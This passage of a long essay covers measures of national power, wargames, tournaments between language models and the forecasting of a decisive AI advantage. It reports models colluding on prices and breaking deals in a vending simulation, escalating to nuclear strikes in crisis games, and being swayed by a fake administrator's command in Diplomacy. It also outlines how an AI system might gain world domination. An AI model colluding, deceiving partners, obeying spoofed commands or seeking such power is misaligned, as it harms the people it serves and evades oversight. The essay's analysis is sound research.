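Biddle's explanation is hard to use in a rating because analysts can count tanks before a war but often learn how well an army fights only once it is fighting. In 2021 Russia's military budget was about 11 times Ukraine's, and many Western analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days of an invasion. In 2022 Russian columns advanced along a few roads with little protection for their supplies, and within six weeks they had withdrawn from northern Ukraine. It was easy to say afterwards that Russia had used its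 forces badly, but that knowledge came too late to improve a prewar rating.

In 2001, Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 wars since 1800 between very unequal sides, including rebellions. The stronger side won about 71% of them. It won 76% when both sides used the same type of strategy, such as two conventional armies meeting in battle, but only 37% when the types differed, as when an army fought guerrillas. Whoever classified the strategies knew how the wars had ended, which may have influenced some of the classifications. But if the true difference is even half as large, a state's strength depends on how its opponent chooses to fight.

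### Why recorded wars are the hardest cases

A national power index might predict wars badly and still measure power well, because of the selection problem. A very weak state will usually give way to a demand from a very strong one, so no war appears in the data. The wars that do occur are mostly those in which both sides thought they had a chance.

Suppose an index gives exactly the right odds for 1,000 quarrels between states, and the weaker side is more willing to fight when its chances are better.

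| Stronger side's chance in a war | Quarrels | Quarrels that become wars | Wars the stronger side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 11 |
| 75% | 300 | 60 | 45 |
| 55% | 100 | 80 | 44 |

The stronger side wins 100 of the 152 wars, or 66%. It also prevails in the 848 quarrels that never become wars, so it prevails in about 95% of all quarrels. A researcher who had only the list of wars would conclude that a perfect index of power was mediocre.

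In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon offered an explanation for why states fight despite the losses war causes. Suppose states A and B both want territory worth 100, A would win a war 75% of the time, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. A can expect 65 from fighting and B can expect 15, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 65 and 85. If they agree on the odds, they should settle, and A's power determines the terms. But if each side believes it would win 75% of the time, each insists on at least 65, and no division can satisfy both.

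Two rival governments can look up each other's population and GDP, so they are more likely to disagree about morale, secret plans, hidden weapons or whether an ally will help. Erik Gartzke's 1999 article *War Is in the Error Term* argues that war results from this kind of uncertainty. An index built from public statistics could therefore predict the terms of peaceful settlements well and still barely predict who wins wars.

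The record of states that start wars fits this account. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?* (2005), found that initiators won only 55% of wars, even though a state that attacks has picked both its opponent and its moment. The 70% in thirdwave's figures comes from a different list of wars and leaves out those without a winner. That omission alone could account for the gap: if initiators won 55 wars out of 100, lost 24 and drew 21, they would have won about 70% of the wars that had a winner.

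Overconfidence among leaders would also explain a low win rate. This is closer to Lindley and Schildkraut's own explanation, in which many attackers misjudge the information available to them. In Fearon's account, both governments may reason well but from different information. Under either explanation, the states in recorded wars would be more evenly matched than their leaders believed.

Part of the failure of CINC, the standard index, comes from its formula rather than from selection. Carroll and Kenkel used the same six measures to predict the same kind of disputes, which had gone through the same selection, and did far better than the capability ratio.

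The evidence on when conflicts begin is also weaker than the argument implies. If outmatched states nearly always yielded, very unequal pairs should fight much less often than equal ones. *The Balance of Power and War* tested this on pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, controlling for distance, shared borders and major-power status. Unequal pairs did fight less, but the difference in the yearly chance of a conflict was negligible. This may be because most pairs have nothing to fight about, so their chance of conflict is already close to zero and can't fall by much.

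The same chapter found that the stronger member of a pair is more likely to start a conflict. In its model, having ten times the other state's CINC score raises the odds of starting a conflict by about 21% compared with having the same score. Being neighbours, by land or across a stretch of sea, multiplies those odds by about 23. Both of the chapter's results can be true, because unequal pairs may fight less often and the stronger side may usually start the conflicts they do have. The chapter presents the results as contradictory, because the first favours power-transition theory and the second favours balance-of-power theory. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports no consensus on whether equal power or a large imbalance is more likely to set off a dispute.

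Weak states also have a reason to resist even when they expect to lose. Todd Sechser argued in 2010 that giving in to a very strong state can invite further demands. In 1939 Finland, with fewer than 4 million people, refused to cede territory to the Soviet Union, which had about 170 million. Finland lost the war and gave up more land than the Soviets had first demanded, but it remained independent. A dataset of wars records this as a Soviet victory and omits any further demands that Finland's resistance may have deterred.

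An index of national power should do best on disputes that end without open conflict, so researchers would need a list of those disputes to test it there. Many of them leave no record, because the weaker government expects to be refused and never raises the issue.

### Power over whom, and to do what

All of this assumes that states have an amount of power that a better formula could measure. Many political scientists doubt that. In 1957 Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do, and expressed the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

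$$\text{A's power} = P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A acts}) - P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does not act})$$

If B would sign a treaty 30% of the time without A's pressure and 70% of the time with it, A's power over B in this matter is 0.4, the difference between the two probabilities. Both probabilities are for a particular target and action, so the same state has a separate amount of power for each combination.

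Dahl tested his method of measuring influence on 34 American senators, ranking them separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy. Some who ranked high on one ranked much lower on the other. Dahl also saw that the method could overrate a chameleon, a senator who guesses which side will win and joins it. Such a senator appears to get their way every time but has no influence. A small state that always votes with the majority at the United Nations would look powerful for the same reason.

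For countries, the second probability is the hard one to measure. *The Balance of Power and War* calls it almost impossible to observe what one government would have done without another's intervention. Researchers turned to counting resources largely because resources are observable.

Counting resources again raises the problem of the exchange rate. Money lets us add apples to haircuts because both have prices. David Baldwin, who argued that a statement about power must specify over whom and in what matter, pointed out that politics has no equivalent of money. Political scientists use the terms "fungibility" and "convertibility" for how easily one kind of power can be turned into another. If fungibility were high, it wouldn't matter much whether a state held its power as ships, cash or alliances.

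In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Kitchen (2026) argues that one kind of power can be converted into another only to a very limited extent, and that no common standard exists for comparing different kinds. Adding them up could still work if one issue dominated world politics, because analysts could then weight each resource by its effect on that issue. Kitchen thinks no issue does, so anyone who produces a single number has to choose arbitrarily what to count and how heavily to weight it.

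Kitchen uses Nigeria to show how fragile the inputs are. In 2014 the government updated how it calculated GDP, and the figure rose 89% overnight. Kitchen notes that no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful. Beckley's measure exaggerates the jump because it squares GDP, which multiplies Nigeria's score by almost 3.6. CINC doesn't use GDP, so Nigeria's score would not have changed. The example is more evidence of bad data than of the nature of power, though, because Nigerians had been producing the uncounted goods for years and the old figure had been too low.

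Spending figures have a different fault. They measure what a government pays for its military rather than the strength it gains. Kitchen points out that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption raise military spending without adding to a country's forces. Current spending also leaves out the weapons a country bought in earlier years.

Kitchen uses the American defeat in Vietnam to argue that power is a capacity, which gives a probability of success rather than success itself. The United States lost, but few people would say that it was weaker than North Vietnam in the 1960s, even in that one relationship. Similarly, a bottle of whiskey on a shelf can make someone drunk, but how drunk depends on who drinks it and where.

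This protects the idea of power from one bad result, but a probability must still be tested against results. Suppose one analyst gave the United States a 99% chance of winning and another gave it 60%, and we trusted them equally at the start. After the American defeat, our trust in the first analyst should fall from 50% to about 2%. We can learn little from a single war about moderate odds, but a lot about extreme ones. The two sides' resources were so unequal that any index based only on resources would have given extreme odds.

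The index may have failed to account for commitment. Kitchen observes that a stronger but less committed state may prevail at first and then lose interest, while the weaker side keeps returning to the issue. North Vietnam was fighting to unify the country, while the United States was not fighting for its survival. An index of resources measures what a state could use in a contest, but the outcome depends on how much of that it is willing to use.

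Using power can also reduce it. The United States has used its central place in the world's payment systems to impose sanctions on foreign banks and firms. Kitchen notes that this has led to calls for other payment systems and reserve currencies. If other countries act on those calls, the United States will be able to exert less pressure from the same financial position next time.

Kitchen recommends assessing power separately in each domain, meaning each area of another state's behaviour that a government wants to influence. Within economics or technology, analysts can often use money as a common unit. Military power is harder to total, even within its own domain, because combining ships, tanks, satellites and cyber forces into one figure requires assuming what sort of fighting to expect. For each domain, analysts would also have to work out whether rank, the size of the gap or the distance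 from the leader matters.

### What money and industry can become

The main reply to this objection is that states can convert some kinds of power into others quite well if they have enough time. In 1939 the United States had an army of about 190,000 soldiers, smaller than those of many European countries, but by 1945 it had more than 8 million. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944. A measure of existing weapons would have badly underrated the United States in 1939, while one based on steel, energy and population would have been much more accurate.

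Industry helps only a state that survives long enough to use it. France in 1940 had a large economy, an overseas empire and a British ally, but German forces defeated it in six weeks. In a short war, the weapons and troops already in place, which Souva's measure counts, matter more. Beckley's and CINC's inputs suit rivalries that last for decades. The best index depends on the length of the contest, which the sides can rarely know when it starts.

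A state can also convert wealth into an army more easily than it can convert an army into wealth or willing allies. Even a rich state needs longer to train a competent officer corps than to build tanks, which may be why states with plenty of oil money and modern weapons have sometimes fought badly.

Another reply is that researchers mostly use these indexes for averages. Suppose the stronger side on some index wins 60% of disputes. Anyone who uses the index to predict individual disputes will be wrong 40% of the time. But across 1,000 independent disputes, the margin of error on that 60% is about 3 percentage points either way, so researchers can use the index to establish that strength matters and roughly how much. Kitchen accepts this use and calls aggregate power a useful baseline for building theories.

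The choice of index can change the answer even for averages. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study of how power and the benefits of the existing order affect conflict, replacing the usual measure of power with DOE scores. They found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had most of the power, which contradicted the original conclusion. Fearon's bargaining account implies this result, since such a state could gain most from a new settlement. In 18 other studies that only needed to control for differences in power, DOE scores usually improved the fit.

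*Relative National Power Codebook* (Moyer, Markle and colleagues, 2024) describes three further indexes of states' shares of world power, which feed into a model that projects 188 countries to 2100. Such projections rest on all the indexes' assumptions about weights and conversion, as well as on assumptions about growth.

Chinese planners have their own measure, comprehensive national power, which Chinese military and civilian institutes have calculated since the 1980s. The institutes combine economic, military and scientific strength with less tangible factors such as diplomacy, but they have weighted these factors differently. In 2017 Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua University, said that China had overtaken the United States on this measure. The following year Tsinghua alumni called for his dismissal, arguing that the claim had misled the government and the public.

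Other indexes could have supported either side of that argument. CINC already put China ahead of the United States in 2007, by 0.199 to 0.142. Beckley's measure, at 2017 exchange rates, put the United States ahead by roughly 11 to one. A Chinese official who believed the CINC figure might take risks that would look reckless to one who believed Beckley's.

Kitchen also worries that governments will try to improve the number instead of their position. While Robert McNamara was American defence secretary in the 1960s, enemy body counts and kill ratios became key measures of progress in Vietnam. The ratios favoured the United States throughout the war.

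## Wargames and simulated competition as tests of strategic skill

Nobody can rerun a war, but simulation designers can restart the same crisis as often as their resources allow, with the same forces and different players. If simulations resemble real rivalry closely enough, they could supply the comparable contests that a rating needs.

### How a professional wargame runs

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and rules or umpires settle the results. Two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reiswitz, developed the modern form in the 1820s. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* describe similar steps:

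1. A sponsor sets a question, and designers write a scenario that gives each side its forces, position and goals.
2. Players take the roles of commanders or governments and choose their moves, often with incomplete information.
3. Adjudicators work out what happens. They may rely on expert judgement, agreement among the players, a computer model or fixed rules.
4. The players learn the results and choose their next moves.
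5. Analysts review the decisions and the reasons the players gave for them.

*Lights Out?*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. CSIS's *Report Launch* explains how the games were adjudicated. One model calculated which ships were available, another how many got through, and a third how their cargo affected Taiwan's energy supply. The players saw each week's results before making decisions for the next, over 20 weeks.

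NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames are "not predictive". Each game follows one set of choices, and other players might have chosen differently. Planners use wargames to find problems and options they had missed, which they then study by other methods.

A good wargame can make its own outcome less likely. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months running a game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34, and Germany won before Britain and Belgium could respond. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Britain reworked its plans because of the game, and its army was in the right place in 1914.

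Wargames are also a poor setting for grading players. Organisers want people to take risks and try unusual ideas, so players may lose because they experimented rather than because they lack skill. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some players refuse to make any decisions for fear of judgement. Publishing a rating for each player would make this problem worse.

### Running the same game again

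In *The First Battle of the Next War*, the think tank CSIS describes running a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The invasion failed in most scenarios, with heavy losses on every side. But Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* notes that only three of the runs used the same basic scenario, while the other 21 changed its assumptions. Even if one side won all three, its true chance of winning could be as low as 37%, because a side with that chance wins three in a row about one time in 20.

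The 21 varied runs tested how much the result depends on the assumptions, which matters more to a planner than a precise win rate. Results also seem to depend heavily on who designs the game. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024), a review of Taiwan wargames from 2016 to 2023, found outcomes ranging from a quick Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure.

Software players make games easy to repeat, although NATO's definition of a wargame requires human players, so such runs would count as computer analysis. Results can still differ widely between runs with the same setup. *MANGO Arena* (2026) had language models run the firms in a supply chain and measured how much each firm's orders magnified the swings in customer demand. It then reran the games with identical prompts, settings and random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events. In one game the factory's figure rose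 from 6.9 to 113.4, and in another the supplier's rose from 8.0 to 134.2.

These differences were large enough to reverse a conclusion about how a fire would affect the chain. In the first set of games, the fire made almost no difference to one model's average factory figure, though some calls to the model had failed in the games without a fire. In the second set, the fire multiplied that figure by about six. Other findings held in both sets, including that both of the models that were rerun magnified demand at every stage.

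*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) attributes such variation to each step setting up the next, so a small early difference can change the whole course of a run. Decisions within one run are therefore not independent, and a thousand decisions from one game are much weaker evidence than one decision from each of a thousand games.

### Rating the side as well as the player

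Unlike chess, most wargames give the two sides different forces and goals. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) adapts Elo by giving each player a separate rating for each side. One of its examples is *Battle for Moscow*, a board game in which the German player has seven turns to capture Moscow and the Russian player has to hold it.

Suppose two programs, A and B, play both sides many times and end up with these ratings:

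| Program | As Germany | As Russia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | −50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | −150 | −50 |
| Average | 100 | −100 | 0 |

When A plays Germany against B, A leads by 300 points and should win 85% of the time. When they swap sides, B leads by 100 points and should win 64% of the time. The German side is worth 200 points on average, and apart from that, A is 100 points better than B. Wise's method separates a player's skill from the value of the starting position, as the odds games did for chess.

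The average ratings don't predict results perfectly. A's 100-point lead implies a 64% score, but A would score only 60% if the players took each side equally often, because in an unbalanced scenario the favored side often wins whoever plays it. A player may also be unusually good with one side, so the value of a starting position can vary from player to player.

The method works only if players can change sides, which governments can't do. Perhaps the best reason to use simulations is that their designers can give the same position to different players.

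Wise also shows how to learn more from each game by counting the margin of victory. If the winner's lead is $\Delta$, the estimated chance that the same side would win a rematch is

$$P = \frac{\Delta^2 + \delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 2\delta^2}$$

A winning margin of $\delta$ gives 67%, and a margin of $3\delta$ gives 91%. But $\delta$ is the designer's judgement of how large a lead is decisive, and that judgement matters when games are scarce. DeepMind tested new versions of its Go programs over 400 games and required a 55% score, which is equivalent to a lead of only 35 Elo points. No human wargame is run anywhere near 400 times.

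### Coalitions against the strongest player

Elo compares two players at a time. In games with three or more, players can join forces against another, so the result depends partly on who wants whom as an ally.

In a hypothetical contest, three actors have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. The stronger side always wins, and allies divide the prize in proportion to their strength, a rule the sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961.

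| Alliance | Strengths | Share for 5 | Share for 4 | Share for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 against 3 | 9 to 3 | 56% | 44% | 0 |
| 5 and 3 against 4 | 8 to 4 | 62.5% | 0 | 37.5% |
| 4 and 3 against 5 | 7 to 5 | 0 | 57% | 43% |

The strongest actor would win any duel but gets nothing here, because the other two each do best by joining forces. Duels alone would put the three in a perfect order, but they wouldn't show that the strongest can lose to an alliance. The strongest would need a strength above 7 to be safe, enough to beat the other two together.

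Luck can change which alliances form even when the actors' strengths stay the same. Under the ratio formula with $m = 2$, the strongest actor (5) wins 61% of duels against the middle actor (4) and 74% against the weakest (3), but only 34% of contests against both together. Yet the weakest now expects 30% of the prize as an ally of the strongest and 28% as an ally of the middle actor, and the middle actor also does slightly better with the strongest. Both therefore have reason to join the leader, whereas the same strengths can produce a coalition against it in another kind of contest.

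The board game Diplomacy tests players on this problem. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War and try to capture more than half of the 34 supply centres on the map. All units are equally strong, so a player usually needs support from another unit to dislodge a defender, and rivals often support each other's attacks. Players negotiate before each move, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

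In 2022 Meta's program Cicero reached human level at the full game of Diplomacy. It combined a small language model with a separate system for planning moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributed its success mainly to better planning rather than better communication.

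Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy, but Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play. They tested each model in 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral, a small model, and scored it on how long it survived, how many supply centres it held and how early it won. The scores correlated at 0.65 with Chatbot Arena ratings, so those ratings account for about 42% of the variation in scores.

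Other players usually became less friendly towards a player whose army grew. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations even when it was strong, but this may have lowered its score. With negotiation, o3 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about the same. Without negotiation, o3 led by 3.1 points, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

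Devstral's results also depended heavily on its instructions. Playing as France in Diplomacy, it won three of ten games with basic instructions and nine of ten when told to attack more. A rating of its skill at Diplomacy would therefore have to include the instructions it was given.

The test does not fully measure how well a model handles coalitions. Six copies of one weak model are less likely to organise against a leader than six capable rivals, so a high score shows that a model can exploit weak neighbours. Player B also overtook player A by exploiting weak opponents in the Elo table where A had a slight edge over everyone.

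### Tournaments between language models

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a general strategic skill. The researchers wrote a program that invents two-player betting games with hidden cards, so that no model could have been trained on them. In one game, players hold three cards each from a deck of eight and can risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 games, and each pair swapped seats under the same random conditions.

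The ranking changed little when the researchers recalculated it from random sets of 12 games; the typical correlation with the full ranking was 0.94. Results matched the ranking for 41 of the 47 pairs of models that played each other, and the six exceptions were small enough to be chance. The ranking also predicted results in six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, better than a leaderboard of general capability did.

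It was much less able to separate the best models. GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 0.72 chips a game, but its margin of error overlapped with those of the next three. Claude Fable 5.1 only tied with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may be partly because the leading models had little room to do better, since they already broke even against perfect play on 27 games that the researchers had solved. Harder games spread the models out more, but the top six models' margins of error still overlapped.

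How much the choice of game matters also depends on which models we compare. Across all 12 models, the variation in a model's strength from game to game was about a third as large as the variation in average strength between models. Without Llama 3.3 70B, which lost far more than any other model, the ratio was about two-thirds. Counting wins instead of chips also gave a noticeably different order, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two.

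Google's Game Arena covers more familiar games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it combines results from ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team word game, into one rating. Each game gets equal weight, however many matches the models play in it. The software schedules fewer new matches between models whose relative ranking is already clear, which cut the number of matches by 62%.

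The combined rating weights all ten games equally, but five of them are two-player board games in which both players see everything, so it rewards skill at those games more than skill at bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues also publish separate results for each game, and they asked 15 AI researchers to rate how much each game depends on six abilities, such as planning and reading other people. A government that wanted a negotiator would look at the results for individual games rather than the combined rating.

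An Elo scale can work for games with more than two players. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models in 18 competitive multi-player games and treated each game as a set of comparisons between pairs of players. Elo predicted the models' win rates against strong, middling and weak opponents to within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 cases. This is better than the theory of coalitions would suggest, perhaps because the models rarely joined forces against a leader. The result shows only that one rating per model fits this group of models in this mixture of games.

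### Crisis simulations

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to full nuclear war, and the two didn't have to match. There were 21 games and 329 turns. Three games pitted a model against a copy of itself, which leaves 18 between different models:

| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | With a deadline | Total |
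|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. Elo ratings based on the totals would put Claude about 81 points ahead and give it a 61% chance of winning whether or not a game had a deadline.

GPT-5.2 was cautious when it had unlimited time, and its opponents learned to exploit its caution. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it escalated sharply. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked on the final turn. Past results were a poor guide here because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed with the stakes and its rivals had adapted to its earlier caution.

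These records cover only 12 games. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 0–4 and 6–2 about 6% of the time. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain the change.

Comparisons between conditions may be more reliable than comparisons between models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models and found that they differed widely in how often they went to war. But adding players to the game made war more likely for all four, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5, 10 for Gemini, 20 for GPT-5 Mini and 30 for Claude Sonnet. A study using only one of these models would have found the right direction of the effect but given little idea of its size.

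### Simulated businesses

Running a business is a useful test because money gives a clear score. In *ERPBench* (2026), models from six families ran firms for six rounds, setting prices, production, purchasing and finance. Each model tackled the same 100 problems twice, once against rivals that followed fixed rules and once in a market with the other five models. DeepSeek had the highest average valuation against the fixed rivals (252 million), and Gemini had the highest when the models competed with one another (264 million).

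This is close to a direct test of whether benchmark scores carry over to competition, because the models and problems stayed the same and only the opponents changed. A firm that tested AI systems against predictable rivals could have chosen the wrong one.

*CEO Arena* (2026) had eight models run competing companies for 500 simulated days. The researchers also replaced each model in turn with a fixed set of rules and reran the market. Comparing the runs comes close to measuring power as Robert Dahl defined it, by the difference an actor makes to what happens. The 27 markets used only three random seeds, so the 24 results for each model are less independent than they look.

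Profits can exaggerate differences in skill. *Market-Bench* (2026) put 20 AI traders in one market, and a few of them took most of the gains. In such a market, a trader may earn many times as much as a slightly less skilled one. The researchers tested only one set of market conditions, so a market with more goods available might reward the same traders much more evenly.

Competitors may also cooperate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a test in which three models ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. They began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, but Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. In the standard version of this test, each model runs a business alone, so its score, which is an average over five runs according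 to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, doesn't show whether it can spot a rival about to break a deal.

### Do the same models lead everywhere?

A general strategic rating would require the same models to do well across very different contests. The leaders so far have been:

| Contest | Leader |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy against weak opponents, 2025 | o3 and Kimi K2, about level |
| Werewolf, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |
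| Nuclear crisis without a deadline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Nuclear crisis with a deadline | GPT-5.2 |
| Invented betting games | GPT-6 Astra, within the margin of error of three others |
| Multi-player social games | GPT-5-mini |
| Firms against fixed rivals | DeepSeek |
| Firms against other models | Gemini |
| Rival vending machines | Claude Opus 5 |

The Werewolf result comes from Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. No developer leads in every contest, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each contest had different entrants. For example, GPT-5-mini might have lost to Claude Opus 5 at social games if they had played each other.

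The cases with the same entrants are more informative. The leader changed when Payne added a deadline, and again when the firms in *ERPBench* faced live rivals. But the ranking in the betting games held up across 50 games and carried over to some quite different games. These results are compatible if a general skill separates strong models from weak ones, while small differences in style decide the order among the best. A single rating would then be most useful for comparisons that are already easy, as with measures of national power.

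### The designers' theory of what wins

Every simulation depends on its designers' beliefs about what leads to victory. In the Taiwan invasion game, the designers assumed that Chinese forces would be as competent at landings as American forces were in 1944 and 1945. If that assumption is wrong, it biases every game that uses it in the same direction, and running more games won't correct the error.

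Scoring rules have the same effect. Two of Payne's deadline games ended on the last turn with nuclear strikes that counted as knockouts, but a real leader might prefer to lose the disputed territory. A model that wins often under these rules could be a dangerous adviser, and its rating would not show this.

The opponents in a simulation may also have weaknesses that real ones don't. Duffy and colleagues told some models to persuade hostile players in Diplomacy, all run by a small model called Mistral Small. A fake administrator's command shifted those players' allegiance more than twice as far as the best honest or dishonest argument. Such a command would be unlikely to win over a human foreign minister, but it might work on a foreign ministry that let such a model handle its negotiations.

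Even excellent wargames leave out some of what matters in real wars. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in 1950 that US Navy games before the Second World War had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. The American defeat in Vietnam is a more serious example. As Wise notes, some strategists had assumed that forces able to defeat the Soviet Union could easily defeat North Vietnam, and a thousand perfect simulations of a war in Europe would not have revealed the mistake.

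A defender of simulation can reply that no single game has to model strategy correctly. If designers with different theories built very different games and the same models kept winning, the result would be hard to attribute to any one theory. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times. Physicians reason similarly when several imperfect tests point to the same illness.

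The reply is sound, but only if the games differ in the ways that matter. Shadarevian and colleagues built their market and negotiation games with the same engine as their card games. Nearly all the contests between models have written rules, a clear score and other language models as opponents, whereas real rivals can break rules, refuse to play or disagree about what counts as winning. Rankings could agree across all these games because the games share these features.

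Agreement between rankings might also reflect general ability rather than strategic skill. The betting-game ranking predicted results in new games better than a general leaderboard did, which suggests that it measured more than general ability. The next step would be to enter the same models in Diplomacy, a crisis simulation and a competitive market, each designed independently, and check whether the combined ranking predicts which models earn more when they run real shops or negotiate with real suppliers.

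## Forecasting a decisive AI advantage

Researchers can run a tournament between AI systems hundreds of times, but a takeover of the world has never happened and could happen at most once. Anyone forecasting one has to reason from what people can measure beforehand.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, an actor has one if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. The definition concerns what an actor could do, so a state that could dominate the world but holds back still qualifies. It also sets a threshold. A state that would win a war for the world 70% of the time, and lose its cities otherwise, is very powerful but hardly has a decisive advantage.

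A company, a state or an AI system acting for itself might hold a decisive AI advantage. A company would start with the best models and a lot of money, but it has no army, and its government could seize its data centres. A state has an army and can tax and regulate companies, but it may not control the AI that puts it ahead. An AI system would start with skill and almost nothing else, and would have to earn or steal everything it used, or persuade people to provide it.

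A company needs a lead over other developers, a state needs one over other states, and an AI system would need one over people and all the AI systems still working for them. A company that is six months ahead of other developers therefore doesn't give its government a six-month lead over other states unless the government can use the company's models.

### Three steps from a lead to domination

The argument that someone will gain a decisive advantage from AI has three steps:

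1. **Lead:** one actor gets ahead in AI capability and stays ahead or pulls further away.
2. **Conversion:** it turns that lead into power, such as money, weapons or control of other people's computers.
3. **Sufficiency:** that power is enough against everyone else, including those who join forces to stop it.

Suppose a forecaster gives the lead a 60% chance, conversion a 50% chance if the lead happens, and sufficiency a 40% chance if both happen. The chance of all three is then 12%. Another forecaster who agrees about the lead but gives each of the other steps 90% gets 49%. If the first forecaster became certain of the lead, their forecast would rise only to 20%.

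| Step | Measurements that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Capability indexes, time horizons, estimates of computing power | Whether rivals can copy the leader |
| Conversion | Odds chess, simulated businesses, company revenue | Whether the same exchange rate holds in other contests |
| Sufficiency | Indexes of national power, records of wars, wargames with several sides | Who would join a coalition, and how hard it would fight |

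### How large the leads are now

American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

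That same month, Stanford University's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, and Fortune (2026) reports that the shrinking gap is in Arena scores, which come from users' votes. A percentage of such a score means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If the top score was around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means the leading model would get about 56% of the votes between the two. A difference that users barely notice in short conversations may be much larger on long or difficult tasks, so Stanford and CAISI could both be right about what they measured.

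More recent estimates are higher. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could be as much as nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes the American lead widening to nine months, from between three and six. Chinese developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and training on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American developers moved to block all three.

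The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from the visible cooling equipment, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

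Comparing single sites could mislead, since a country can spread its chips over many of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare all the chips Nvidia and Huawei make and find an even larger gap, with Huawei's total computing power roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease by 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow.

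China is months rather than years behind the United States in models, despite its large lag in chips, partly because its developers could copy models and rent chips. It is ahead in electricity, which data centres also need, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that the enormous number of power plants it is building could help narrow the AI gap. It seems well behind in cyberattack ability. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it comes from one benchmark with 41 tasks.

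### Is research speeding up?

A small lead could become a large one if the leader's AI systems speed up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

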